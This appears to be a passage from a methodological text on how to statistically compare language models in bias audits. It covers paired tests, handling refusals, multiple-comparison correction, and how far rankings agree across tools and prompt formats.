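Elbouanani and colleagues directly compared Llama 3 70B with Qwen 2.5 72B, using both models' scores for the same politicians, countries and companies. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. It works like a sign-flip test on ranks, so one extreme item has little influence. Its disadvantage is that it tests ranks, whereas audit tables usually report averages, which can lead to a different conclusion.

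The rules for pooled F1 scores, repeated replies and related questions are the same as in single-model tests.

The auditor also has to decide what "more biased" means. Models that score −0.3 and +0.3 are equally far from neutral, but the swap test would find a difference between them because their biases point in opposite directions. If the directions are clear in advance, the auditor can reverse the sign of one model's scores and run the same test to compare the amount of bias. Otherwise, comparing absolute averages tends to make the model with less data look more biased, because noise pushes an absolute value away from zero.

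### When the models are scored on different questions

A direct test needs a score from both models on every question, which the explicit and implicit metrics don't provide. In Biester's study, each model's behaviour determined which questions counted towards which metric. GPT-4o has an implicit score for about 24 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for about 85. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share only about 12 questions.

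The auditor could test those 12 questions alone, but the result would cover only questions that led both models to leave out the gender. A better method is to give every reply a score, using whichever of the two metrics covers it and counting a reply with no results as zero. Biester combined the two metrics in this way to compare sports. The published figures allow a rough version for the models:

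| Model | Explicit score | Implicit score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

GPT-4o mini has the lowest implicit score and the highest explicit score, but its combined score is close to the others. Five of the six models have combined scores within 0.04 of one another, which is less than one standard error of a difference if the scores vary as much as assumed above. The large gaps within each column come mostly from how the models divided their replies between the two metrics.

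The combined score can make an inaccurate model look unbiased, because a reply that names the wrong countries matches neither podium and scores close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest F1 of the six models, so its low bias score may partly reflect wrong answers instead of equal treatment.

The same problem arises when models can decline to answer. The BBQ benchmark asks which of two people fits a description when the text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is "unknown". Havinga counted how often decision models still named a person in the gender questions. IBM's granite-switch did so 347 times, and 76% of those answers matched the stereotype. Perplexity's pplx-decider did so 43 times, and 81% matched. pplx-decider looks more biased by that percentage, but granite-switch gave about 264 stereotyped answers and pplx-decider about 35. If each question scores +1 for a stereotyped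 answer, −1 for the reverse and 0 for "unknown", granite-switch's average is almost seven times as high.

Audits handle refusals differently. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which covers eleven models, leaves refusals out of the bias scores and reports them as non-response rates. *BiasLab* (2026) gives a neutrality rate next to each score and warns that one model, GLM-4.7 Flash, was neutral 41% to 55% of the time, so its scores describe only the remaining replies. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting "declined" as a separate outcome. Counting refusals as zero bias makes a model look less biased for not answering, and dropping them can remove a model from the comparison for behaviour that may be correct.

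### Fifteen comparisons among six models

With K models there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models give 15 comparisons on each metric and 45 on three metrics. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured what happens without correction. In 2,000 simulated evaluations, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and each pair's underlying scores had a correlation of 0.5. These are the rates at which each method found at least one false difference at the 0.05 level:

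| Method | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Six uncorrected pairwise tests | 0.192 |
| Six pairwise tests with Bonferroni correction | 0.042 |
| One test of all four models together | 0.052 |

Six independent tests would give a rate of 0.265. The simulated rate is lower because the six comparisons share models. If one model scores unusually well by chance, it tends to beat all three others, so false positives occur together.

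A repeated-measures analysis of variance tests all four models together, with the null hypothesis that every model has the same average. It compares the variation among the models' averages with the variation that remains after removing the differences between questions. A permutation version would shuffle all the model labels within each question and record the largest gap between any two averages. Either test can show that the models differ, but the auditor needs corrected pairwise tests to find out which ones. Holm's method on the pairwise p-values already controls the family-wise error rate, so the joint test is optional.

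Mandujano Reyes then applied the methods to real answers from six open models, each with 6 or 7 billion parameters, to the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairwise differences, 5 were significant before correction and 3 after either Bonferroni or Holm. Because the other 12 were not significant after correction, the data do not support ranking the models from first to sixth.

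One of the three remaining differences was not significant under a mixed-effects model of the same data, which gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033. Pairing mattered less than correction here. It reduced the standard error of a difference by about a fifth, but 5 model pairs were significant before correction whether or not the test was paired.

These are accuracy scores, not bias scores, so the count of 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how many models in a bias audit will differ. The number of comparisons and the need to correct for them are the same for any metric, but the benefit of pairing may differ. Pairing helps with accuracy because some questions are hard for every model. A bias score such as the F1 on a men's event minus the F1 on the women's event has already removed much of that shared difficulty, so pairing helps only if the models lean the same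 way on the same questions. Biester's results by sport suggest that they often do.

### Ten audit tools and ten models

A significant difference between two models on one metric doesn't show that a different bias metric would put them in the same order. Guey and colleagues tested this for occupational gender bias with the ten tools and ten models described at the start. Their questions covered 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 items per tool. On two of the tools, BBQ and BiasAsker, the models gave neutral answers almost every time, so the main analysis uses the other eight:

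| Tool | What the model does | Average size of bias | Average with sign | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an invented person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
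| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes a reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions | 0.04 | 0.00 | −1.89 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight tools detect bias, because the confidence intervals for the average size exclude zero. This is weak evidence for the last three tools, because chance alone keeps an unsigned average above zero, and resampling the models doesn't change that. The signed average is more informative. When Guey and colleagues resampled the items, its sign stayed the same in 95% to 100% of samples for the first five tools, but in only 52% for Reference Letters and 51% for Discrim-Eval, about what chance would give.

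Reliability measures whether a tool would order the models the same way on new items. Guey and colleagues split each tool's items in half, scored the models on each half and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Since half a test is noisier than a whole one, they adjusted r to 2r/(1 + r). A value of 1 means the halves agree perfectly. Negative values mean they disagree, and the adjustment exaggerates them, so −1.89 means only that there was no usable signal. Differences between models made up at most 12% of the variance in any tool's scores, and most of the rest came from differences between items.

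To compare the tools' rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. If m tools rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average of the rank sums. W is 1 if every tool gives the same order and 0 if the rank sums are all equal. They built a null distribution by shuffling each tool's ranks 20,000 times. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every item of the hiring test, so they ranked the other nine models.

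The observed W was 0.07 (p = 0.83). Random rankings gave an average W of 0.12, and only values above 0.23 would have been significant, so the tools agreed no more than expected by chance. For example, GPT-5.2 had the lowest score of the ten models on Marked Personas (0.16) but one of the largest in magnitude on the hiring test (−0.62). Mistral Large had the highest score on Marked Personas (0.75) and exactly zero on hiring, so a buyer comparing the two models would choose differently depending on the test.

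Low reliability could explain this result even if the tools measure exactly the same thing. In that case, the expected correlation between two tools' scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.56 for the hiring test and WinoBias but only 0.07 for BiasLab and OpinionQA.

### Adding six weaker models

Guey and colleagues tried to separate noise from real disagreement by adding six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. If the ten recent models are too similar to rank, a more varied group should raise both reliability and agreement.

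Reliability rose for several tools, from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between the tools did not become significant. Among the six tools that scored every model, W was 0.16 for the recent models (p = 0.51), 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker models alone (p = 0.68). Only two of the six tools rated the weaker group as more biased than the recent one.

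Guey and colleagues infer that the tools measure different things, which they describe as the better-supported explanation but not a proven one. The control is weaker than it looks, because a reliability of 0.22 or 0.13 is still low, and Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval remained negative. It also left out the hiring test and WinoBias, the two most reliable tools. The stronger evidence is the split in direction described at the start, which pure noise would not produce. Hiring and BiasLab, which force a choice or a judgement, fall on one side, and Marked Personas, WinoBias and OpinionQA fall on the other.

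The tools' rankings of the models also showed no significant agreement for social class (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). They showed some agreement only for age (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). The age result covers seven models, because three had no usable score on at least one tool, and it lost significance when Guey and colleagues left out the tools that barely distinguished the models (p = 0.054 or 0.14, depending on which tools they dropped).

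They list many limitations. They rebuilt all ten tools instead of running the original code, and have not checked their versions against published scores. BiasLab is their own tool, and they wrote the hiring test for this study. All the questions are in English. With nine models and eight tools, the agreement test can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

They also estimate how many items each tool would need to reach a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar. The hiring test would need about 38 instead of 12, Marked Personas 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These estimates are rough because they are based on reliabilities that are uncertain.

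In Kumar's results, ten models scored close together on one set of test items. Their average English scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.552, and five of them were between 0.533 and 0.537. Those five scores span less than Kumar's noise floor of 0.008, so their order could change unless rewording moves all the models together. The order also changed with the language. OLMo-2 7B had the second-highest score in English but the lowest in Swahili, where BLOOMZ 7B had the highest.

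Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found similar disagreement among three methods applied to five models. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ, second when another model judged the replies and third in a sentiment analysis of the replies. This evidence is weaker than Guey and colleagues', because Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye, and five models can easily change places by chance. One of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, was also the judge. Berrayana and colleagues recommend comparing models by rank instead of by absolute score, but ranks are no more stable than the scores used to calculate them.

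### One person at a time or two side by side

The question's format can also change how models rank, even when the subject stays the same. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing benchmarks into two formats. The isolated format asks about one person, for example whether a school should hire Mary. The comparative format asks the model to choose between Mary and James. In both formats, the text gives no reason to prefer either person. They tested ten main models, collecting 25 replies to each prompt and presenting the two options in both orders.

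Their score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference. In the comparative format, it is the share of choices for one group minus the share for the other. In the isolated format, it is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes", divided by the sum of those rates. Marcuzzi and colleagues report the comparative score and its distance from the isolated one, from which the size of the isolated score follows. These are the sizes for four models on two benchmarks about men and women:

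| Model | Favourable decision, isolated | Favourable decision, comparative | Author of a toxic sentence, isolated | Author of a toxic sentence, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For favourable decisions, Llama 3.1 70B was the least biased of the ten models in the isolated format and the most biased in the comparative one. The isolated scores were all 0.05 or less, so their order may be due to chance. For toxic sentences, the scores were large in both formats, but the order still changed. Gpt-oss-120b had the highest isolated score and the second-lowest comparative one.

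Marcuzzi and colleagues tested the gap in bias scores between isolated questions and comparisons by swapping each prompt's replies between the two formats 10,000 times. Most of the gaps were significant. They conclude that isolated questions give an illusion of fairness and that comparison exposes hidden bias. But part of the gap is arithmetic, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large score. Suppose a model says yes to every woman and to 90% of men. Its isolated score is (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.05. If it has to choose between a woman and a man, the same preference could lead it to pick the woman every time, for a score of 1. Havinga found this effect within single models. One model gave an average probability of 0.59 to "girl" as the writer of a child's phrase with no gender cue, but "girl" was 89% of its gendered top answers.

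Removing the instructions to reason step by step also lowered Llama 3.1 70B's comparative score for favourable decisions from 0.77 to 0.24. The difference between the formats almost disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer the question.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, only in English and only for gender, race and religion. They note that the models may have seen the public benchmarks in training. They did not test whether the two formats rank the models differently, so the reversals in the table have no p-values.

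Havinga recommends that an audit read a model's output the way the application does. The isolated score is relevant when an employer's software rates applications one at a time, and the comparative score is relevant when it picks a candidate from a shortlist. A model that does well on one score may do badly on the other.
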